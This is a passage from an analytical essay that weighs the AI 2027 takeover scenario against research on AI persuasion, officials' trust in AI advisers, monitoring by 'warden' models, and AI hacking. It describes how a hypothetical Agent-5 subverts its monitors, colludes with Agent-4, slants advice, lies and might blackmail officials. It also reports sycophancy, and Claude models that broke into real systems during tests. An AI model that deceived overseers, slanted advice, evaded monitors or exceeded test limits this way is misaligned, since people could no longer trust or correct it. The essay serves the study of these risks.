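The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. This is a large effect for one short chat, but it falls far short of controlling what people believe.

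The findings on personal information conflict with an earlier experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated online with a human or with GPT-4, which in some debates was given facts about them such as their age and politics. When GPT-4 had those facts and one side was more persuasive, that side was GPT-4 64.4% of the time. The later experiments deserve more weight because they were many times larger and tested several kinds of tailoring, but they used only a few facts about each person. A chatbot that someone has used for years could have much more information about them.

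AI is far less persuasive when it can't hold a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested single messages about American politics, written by 24 models, on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come only from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

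Other studies of single texts support the same conclusion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's texts on ten divisive issues changed readers' views no more than neutral texts did, although special training made a small model more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared appeals for cancer charities in the style of social media posts and found that those written by AI raised slightly more money than those written by people.

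Researchers disagree about how much of the difference is due to conversation itself. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one. In the much larger 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. If they are right, an AI trying to change people's minds would do much better by getting them to talk to it than by flooding the internet with posts.

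### False claims work too

An AI that persuades by listing facts may not leave people better informed, because some of those facts may be wrong. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other approaches.

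The falsehoods do not seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, a co-author of the study, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models seem to become less accurate when they are pushed to make more and more claims.

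In the contest with the debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded listeners about equally well. There was almost no link between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener felt lied to.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which nearly 4,000 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for it or against it. For the first experiment, the researchers removed the safeguards that the AI's developers had built in. That AI raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference in size small enough to be due to chance. Participants also rated the AI as more informative and less adversarial when it was promoting the theory. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in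 place, was almost as effective at spreading false beliefs.

One participant's change of belief came close to what people imagine as mind control. Before the conversation, this person put the chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour at 49%. After GPT-4o presented invented evidence, they put it at 99%. After a second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims, they put it at 10%.

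The other participants followed a similar pattern, and corrections left them believing the theory less than they had at the start. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained about as good at debunking them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

These remedies all depend on who controls the AI. A company can tell its chatbot to be truthful, but a hostile superintelligence would ignore the instruction if it could. Someone also has to notice the lie and send a correction that people will read. In the experiment, the researchers knew which conversations were deceptive and corrected them immediately. In AI 2027, nobody in authority knows that Agent-5 is lying, and most people ignore those who suspect it.

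### From opinions to actions

People can change a survey answer without having to act on it, so the change may be a poor guide to what they will do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, giving their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

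But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both studies. Listing facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The most effective strategy let the AI mix all the techniques, such as helping people plan when and how they would act and asking for a small commitment before a larger one.

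Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among existing supporters. An AI seeking power would need people to act for it, so motivating its supporters would be more useful than converting its opponents. In AI 2027, Agent-5 does much the same with officials who already want to beat China.

The fourth experiment in the contest with the debaters tested whether AI could beat professionals at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

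The result shows that AI can beat professionals at more than changing survey answers, but the stakes were tiny. The researchers had given participants the money a few minutes earlier, and signing a petition takes a minute. We can't infer from a donation of 21 pence that an AI could persuade someone to leave their job, hide a server in their house or disobey an order.

### How long the effects last

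In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same proposals, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI had moved these people's opinions by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points of that remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

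Other studies show the same decline at earlier stages. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Some changes in belief may last longer. Caffier and colleagues describe a 2024 study of 2,190 people who believed in conspiracy theories. Personalised conversations with an AI weakened their belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months.

A small effect that lasts ten months is remarkable for 14 minutes of text, and it suggests that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But an effect this small is a poor basis for lasting control unless the AI can keep talking to people. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations build on one another or each adds less than the one before.

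An AI could also time its conversations for when they matter most, such as the week of an election. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed their preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), it is unclear whether the conversations would have the same effect in a real campaign.

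### Who would agree to talk

Almost everyone in these experiments had volunteered and was paid to take part. They read what the AI wrote because that was the task. Outside an experiment, most voters would close the chat window, and people who care least about politics might be the hardest to keep talking.

The number of people an AI reaches matters as much as its skill at persuading them. Suppose a tenth of a country's voters had conversations with an AI like those in the contest, and responded as the volunteers did. The electorate's average opinion would shift by about 1.3 points at first, but the shift would shrink to 0.2 points after ten months. That could decide a close election, but it would not turn a hostile population into a loyal one. If the AI could reach only one voter in a hundred, even the immediate shift would be about 0.1 points.

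AI's greatest advantage over human campaigners is scale. In a country with 50 million voters, reaching a tenth of them would take 5 million conversations and nearly 1.2 million hours of human work. At the £140 an hour the researchers paid the canvassers, this would cost more than £160 million. An AI company could run the conversations simultaneously and at far lower cost. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations already reportedly use AI to exchange messages with voters.

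Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a superintelligence running such a service would not have to recruit or pay them. It could slant a few answers at a time without ever starting an argument. We can learn less from the experiments about this kind of influence, because they mostly measured open attempts to persuade. Even a model with no intention to mislead can have one-sided knowledge. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whose commentary on the voter experiments Nature Asia quotes, warn that AI persuasion can spread uneven inaccuracies even when the model is instructed to be truthful.

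Warning people that a message was written by AI may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Competition may protect people better. If several companies offer equally good chatbots, their influence may partly cancel out, as that of rival newspapers does. But if one company or one AI controls most of the conversations, nobody will be making the opposite case at the same speed.

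### Friends and companions

Emotional dependence remains the least tested of the four claims. In AI 2027, Agent-5 appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar and is a more engaging conversation partner than any human. For senior officials, losing it would feel as disabling as losing a laptop and a best friend together. Someone who feels this way only has to find reasons not to switch it off, and doesn't need to accept any particular argument.

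In the donation experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers, though they may have rated whoever convinced them more generously. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) addresses the question more directly by varying how warm an AI assistant is and whether it uses what it knows about a person's background. Participants then decide whether to accept a budget for Harborview, an imaginary city that faces flooding. The experiment can measure trust, but a single chat about an imaginary city can't create the attachment that comes from relying on someone every day.

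The contest with the debaters has the same gap, because its persuaders and listeners were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we know can be unusually effective, so the AI might be less persuasive than a trusted friend. But the same reasoning suggests that an AI could become much more persuasive once people trusted it as a friend, after a year of daily conversations in which it had usually given good advice.

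## Winning the trust of officials

The takeover in AI 2027 depends on a few people: the ten members of OpenBrain's oversight committee, the president, and the politicians and commanders who start consulting Agent-5 in December 2027. These officials talk every day to an adviser that has almost always been right, whereas the volunteers in the persuasion experiments had one conversation with a stranger.

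People who trust an adviser accept claims they haven't examined, because the adviser's earlier claims turned out to be right. An AI that officials trust therefore doesn't have to out-argue anyone. It can influence officials by choosing which facts reach them.

### From useful tool to indispensable adviser

In AI 2027, this trust starts to grow before Agent-5 exists. In the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's managers begin asking Agent-3 how to allocate resources and how to deal with the government. They are wary of relying on it at first but relax as its short-term advice proves good.

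Agent-5 inherits the officials' trust in November. It has designed much of the system that monitors it, and its monitors are three older models. Two are obsolete, and the third, Agent-4, is secretly on its side. Agent-5 also produces impressive prototypes to show what it could do with more freedom, such as run power plants better or launch untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is jubilant and gives it more autonomy.

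Once senior officials start consulting Agent-5, it soon knows everything important that happens in the government. It can tell an official what a particular senator wants and suggest that she might support the official's plan in return. It mostly obeys the rules. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that it might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

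Agent-5 has good reason to be careful, because small risks add up. If each act of blackmail had a 1% chance of being exposed, 50 of them would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one scandal. Suppose Agent-5 also lies to each of 500 officials three times a year, and aides check one claim in 20 thoroughly enough to expose a lie. Each official would have only a 14% chance of catching it in a year, but together the aides would catch about 75 lies.

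Slanting its advice, for example by leaving out good arguments against what it wants, is safer for Agent-5 than lying, because one exposed lie could make every official stop trusting it. In AI 2027, a few people notice Agent-5 doing this, but their evidence is circumstantial. Others dismiss them because earlier warnings about AI-made weapons and stock market crashes did not come true.

### Following advice when it is wrong

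Experiments show that people often fail to separate good AI advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge 20 cases each, such as whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o predicted each outcome and was right between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

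People who read explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, so their answers were no more accurate. More persuasive explanations did not meaningfully change accuracy either. This happened even though participants learned the right answer after each case, whereas officials often wait years to find out whether advice was good.

Civil servants don't seem to defer to machines just because they are machines. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who were no more willing to follow a computer's prediction than a human expert's. But the test came shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly relying on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The scandal may have made the civil servants unusually cautious.

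Deference can also be sensible. If an official is right 80% of the time and an adviser 95%, the official does best by always following the adviser, unless the official can tell which 5% of the advice is wrong. A hostile adviser is dangerous because it can choose which 5% to get wrong. It could be honest about budgets and storms for a year, then mislead the official about its own safety.

### Flattery and attachment

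AI models tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that users trusted the flattering answers more.

The effect on decisions is less clear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people made 30 kinds of choices, some of them after talking to an AI. The AI's advice favoured whatever each person was already inclined to do, but talking to an ordinary chatbot made people's choices less polarised on average.

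An AI would gain more influence over politicians by occasionally disagreeing with them and turning out to be right than by flattering them. Flattery might make it popular, but an AI that only agreed with politicians couldn't steer them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, an essay from early 2026 by someone who has run tabletop exercises created by the AI 2027 team, describes a hypothetical politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician starts listening to the AI.

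Some users become attached to a chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a friend, and the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot may not have caused this, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

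The GPT-4o episode only partly supports AI 2027. Attached users made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw the model, but the company did so once most of them had moved to another one. Officials who gave up Agent-5 would have no equally good replacement and would be at a disadvantage against any rival who kept it.

### Steering people who don't notice

Chatbots use persuasive techniques even when nobody asks them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 everyday conversations with five models and found at least one such technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies analysed. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 69% of replies. Of 372 Reddit comments people had written on the same topics, 63% used a persuasive technique, and a far smaller share appealed to logic.

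These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers also counted encouragement and compliments as techniques and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. But officials may struggle to spot an AI pushing an agenda if its honest advice sounds just as persuasive.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested hidden agendas directly in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so a reader choosing blindly would pick a promoted book about 20% of the time.

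| Method of promotion | Readers who chose a promoted book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed promoted books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
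| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot hid its intentions, its effect above the 20% expected by chance fell by roughly half. If the same trade-off applied to Agent-5, it would lose much of its influence over any single decision by working in secret. But so few people noticed the promotion that Agent-5 would have many chances to try again. Most readers also stood by their choice after learning about the promotion, and the share who preferred their book to a $1 bonus fell by only about five percentage points.

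Choosing a free e-book matters far less than approving a weapons programme, and people probably take more care when more is at stake. Officials also have staff to check things for them. The experiment is better evidence that people fail to notice steering than that an AI could steer a government.

### AI in government today

Politicians and armed forces are already using AI for advice. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked AI for a second opinion, and critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. In Britain, records released that year showed that the technology minister, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans to put leading AI models on every Pentagon network, including classified ones. *Powerful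 misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* reports that a senior American general said he and "Chat" had become "really close lately".

AI has already misled officials too. In late 2025, police in the English West Midlands helped to keep fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham. Their evidence mentioned an earlier visit by the team to Britain that Microsoft's Copilot had invented, and nobody caught the mistake before the decision. When it came to light, the chief constable had to apologise, and he soon left his job.

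The police trusted a tool much less reliable than Agent-5 would be. But outsiders could check whether the match had taken place, and there were consequences when they did. A misleading forecast of China's intentions would be far harder to expose.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described how such reliance might grow. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him imagining AI so capable that an American president could not do better than follow its advice. He thought society might then drift in a strange direction even if no person or AI meant harm.

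No large experiment has tested whether AI can persuade senior officials, who are few, busy, and unlikely to volunteer. Most of the evidence therefore comes from anecdotes and from experiments on people with much less power and much less to lose.

### What human lobbyists achieve

AI 2027 describes Agent-5's methods as ordinary lobbying. Political scientists have studied lobbying for decades and found that lobbyists rely heavily on access. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom were campaign donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the group mentioned the donations.

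Personal connections matter as well. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. They still had their expertise, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

Lobbyists also help politicians do things they already want to do. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying works mainly as a subsidy to allies, rather than by changing minds. Legislators have too little time and staff to work on every cause they support, so lobbyists provide research, political intelligence and labour for the causes they share.

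This fits Agent-5 very well. A human lobbyist can help only a few offices, but Agent-5 could give every office in Washington the equivalent of a large expert staff. It would not need donations to get a meeting, because officials would come to it for help with their work.

The research also casts doubt on the claim that Agent-5 needs only the skill of a typical corporate lobbyist, because lobbyists are better at preventing change than at bringing it about. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of them, and the side with more money had little advantage.

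Agent-5's first aim, to avoid being shut down, only requires the committee to carry on as before, so an average lobbyist might achieve it. Its later aims, which include taking humans out of the military chain of command and creating zones without normal regulation, are radical changes of a kind that ordinary lobbyists rarely achieve. The scenario relies heavily on fear of China to bring them about.

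### Rivals, interests and institutions

A reader commenting on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* pointed out that human technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and that politicians sometimes trust them too much. This causes problems but has not destroyed democracies. The reader expected the same of AI advisers, unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to their advisers on almost everything.

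The essay's author replied that an AI would combine the roles of adviser and executive assistant. It would summarise documents, filter messages and decide what deserved attention, so the official might never see evidence against the AI. A human adviser would also find it harder to mislead many decision-makers at once. In the essay's main example, an AI persuades a politician that a loyal adviser is working against them. Staff reports and emails from constituents seem to confirm this, but they all trace back to the same AI.

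The reader then agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI as capable as Agent-5 on every question of strategy. But he thought it misleading to call this persuasion, since leaders would be deferring because the AI was so competent. The two ended up disagreeing mainly about what to call the danger and how capable an AI would have to be to cause it.

Officials might also consult several AIs. In the AI Futures Project scenario where OpenBrain has close rivals, an official could ask a competitor's AI to check Agent-5's advice. This would help only if the AIs do not collude and the official has time to weigh their disagreements. The essay adds that officials who distrust every AI could lose out to colleagues who move faster by trusting one.

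Advisers can lose officials' trust quickly, but sometimes only after officials have acted on their advice. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, a group led by the Iraqi exile Ahmed Chalabi gave the US government defectors' stories about Saddam Hussein's weapons. The stories proved false. In May 2004 the Pentagon stopped funding the group, and Iraqi police raided Chalabi's home with American support. By then the United States had been occupying Iraq for more than a year.

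Chalabi was influential largely because many senior officials already wanted to remove Saddam. Other officials had doubted his sources, but that didn't stop the war. Agent-5 has the same advantage, since the committee and the president already want to beat China before they hear its advice. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander adds that if the economy grew by 50% a year with full automation and 25% with half-hearted automation, delaying for more than about a year with China close behind would amount to slow-motion national suicide.

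Officials' interests can also work against an AI. A general may not want machines to replace soldiers, and a senator may not want to lose a factory to a special economic zone. Opposition parties gain by exposing a government's mistakes. Agent-5 would have to satisfy or outmanoeuvre many such people. It could trade favours, but each deal would give another person a chance to notice what it was doing.

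Courts and elections are slower checks, since a lawsuit can take years and Americans vote for Congress only every two years. In AI 2027, Agent-5 goes from its first release inside OpenBrain to broad influence over the government in about two months. If that took several years, courts and voters would have many more opportunities to intervene.

### A second AI that gives warnings

Officials could also use one AI to watch another. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 online participants, who each made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to recommend, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of these decisions, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate.

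Half of the participants had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings, but could not block anything or see the manipulative AI's reasoning. Participants did what the manipulative AI's hidden goal required 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

The warden was an older, weaker model than the one it was watching. In a larger set of simulated conversations, in which AI models also played the people, wardens much less capable than the manipulator still cut its success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. A government might therefore not need a warden as clever as the AI it was watching. But the models in these tests were only a few steps apart in capability. The gap between Agent-5 and an AI that officials could safely trust might be far larger, and Agent-5 might find ways to mislead the warden too.

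Warnings helped least with hiring, where they reduced the manipulator's success by 19 points, compared with 38 to 45 points in the other three decisions. The 19-point reduction could have been due to chance. The warden found it hard to tell manipulation from a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses. An AI trying to turn a politician against a loyal adviser would also be asking the politician to judge a person.

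False alarms are a problem too. When the first AI was honest, participants with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision. Suppose an official has 1,000 conversations with AI and ten of them are manipulative. At the rates in the experiment, a warden would prevent three or four bad decisions but also about 85 good ones. Preventing one of the bad decisions might matter more than losing all the good ones, but an official who kept getting mistaken warnings would be tempted to switch the warden off.

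Timely, specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. In the book experiment, telling readers that the chatbot would promote some books made no clear difference to what they chose. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a more specific warning, which told people which way the AI had been instructed to push them. Such a warning works only if someone knows what the AI is trying to do, and in AI 2027 nobody in authority does.

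### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give it that power, and in many cases should. Amodei, Anthropic's head, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to keep control of the future.

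Amodei replied on the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing government to AI a terrible idea, but had mixed feelings about letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Axios, which published Mills's article, stands by it.

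Some people doubt that these denials reflect what the industry believes. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes meeting someone at a leading AI company who did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but saw no other option. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's guess, which is not based on a survey, that 30–40% of people in AI safety support a handover.

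Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, opposes the idea that AI will sideline humans but thinks much of the industry has quietly accepted it. In an October lecture at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson (2026), he said that people in the industry accept it because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026).

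The dispute is evidence about AI companies, not about politicians, who have more to lose from giving up power. But it suggests that a government worried about Agent-5 could not count on everyone who builds and understands such systems to resist it. All the executives involved now publicly reject handing government over to AI, which makes an open transfer of power less likely. In AI 2027, however, nobody proposes one. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and officials almost always give it.

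## Hacking and the balance between attack and repair

For an AI that runs in a data centre and has no robots, breaking into computers is the most direct way to affect the outside world because, unlike giving advice, it doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to act.

### What AI 2027 claims

In AI 2027, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In January 2027 the safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Officials see its abilities in February, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Later, Agent-4 runs the company's own security, and Agent-5 offers to launch untraceable attacks on China. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has completely subverted its monitoring system.

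Even so, hacking doesn't defeat China. After China steals Agent-2, the US president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections.

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025), a co-author of AI 2027, measures hacking skill by a "hacking horizon". This works like METR's time horizon, except that it covers only hacking and the yardstick is a team of five top professionals.

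| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| How much OpenBrain's side slows DeepCent | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| How much DeepCent's side slows OpenBrain | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

A 40% slowdown means that DeepCent's progress multiplier in December 2027 is 200 instead of about 333. Dean based these figures partly on a poll of about ten security professionals. On average, they thought one side would need a hacking horizon about 23 times as long as the other's to gain an extra month's lead from three months of sabotage. OpenBrain's horizon in December is 50 times as long as DeepCent's, yet DeepCent continues to make progress. By these numbers, superhuman hacking widens a lead but does not stop a well-defended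 rival.

### The first AI skill to matter between states

Alexander expected hacking to be among the first AI skills to affect relations between states. On Astral Codex Ten, he gave three reasons: AI is improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies or bomb-making chemicals, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

He thought governments would then restrict freely downloadable models that people could retrain to hack, and would be less willing to pause AI development while China built an army of automated hackers. The one benefit he saw was that governments would have to face hard security questions before AI could make biological weapons, so some rules might already be in place by then.

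AI's hacking skills improved very quickly. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

### The weakness in HAWK

A striking result of 2026 concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. HAWK, a digital signature scheme that its designers hoped would withstand future quantum computers, was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

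Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength, taking about 60 hours and costing about $100,000 in computing. Breaking the smallest version had seemed to need about 2⁶⁴ steps, and the attack cut this to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the standards process on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026).

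HAWK's designers were impressed but did not think the AI's work was beyond human reach. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Daan van Gent, who had been working towards an attack, says only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, notes that a human reached similar results later the same week. The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, but making the scheme as secure as planned would leave it too inefficient to compete.

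Nobody was using HAWK, so the attack harmed no one and may have prevented harm. The same model made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data, 200 to 800 times faster. Even that attack is still far from practical, and full AES remains unbroken. Some ciphers may have no weakness for even a superintelligence to find.

### Models that entered real systems

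Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

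These incidents show that current models can get past the ordinary defences of companies that aren't expecting them. They are weaker evidence about armed forces or intelligence agencies, which expect attacks every day. But an AI can cause a break-in without being superhuman, or even hostile.

### Twice as many flaws

Software companies and researchers record security flaws in a public catalogue called CVE. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026, and another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations have also been clearing backlogs, and that many free software projects are getting proper scrutiny for the first time.

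VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share has barely changed while the total has doubled, so twice as many flaws are in use. Other counts show slower growth. Recorded flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*), so the annual rate rose by about two-thirds.

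So attacks have increased, but probably by less than discoveries of flaws have. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to exploit flaws that developers have already fixed, before users install the fix.

### Found but not fixed

The slowest step is often deciding whether a reported flaw is real. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and free software projects access to Mythos to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some of the flaws it finds itself and keeps a public ledger of them.

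By 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous eight weeks the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. It is fairer to compare the fixes with the flaws Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, puts these at 4,866 in addition to the 217, so maintainers had fixed about 4%.

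VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and is openly critical of the project. Anthropic (2026) counts findings before anyone has checked them, so many may not be real flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. VulnCheck found 442 catalogue entries that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Attackers had used two of those flaws.

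Still, Anthropic agrees that checking is the bottleneck. In October it had a list of more than 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each report takes hours or days to assess, although the repair is usually quick. Many accurate reports also describe ordinary bugs with no effect on security. Of 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's scanner, the project decided that 19 did not describe security flaws and confirmed six, all minor.

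Organisations with enough staff cope much better. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month before June and 1,415 in October (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*). Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Firefox's developer, Mozilla, now resolves hundreds of issues in a single release.

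AI could also write the repairs, but it has been less good at this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models often fixed only part of the problem or changed how the program behaved. The researchers chose hard cases, and companies have since released stronger models, so the gap may already be smaller.

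### Why the balance can tip either way

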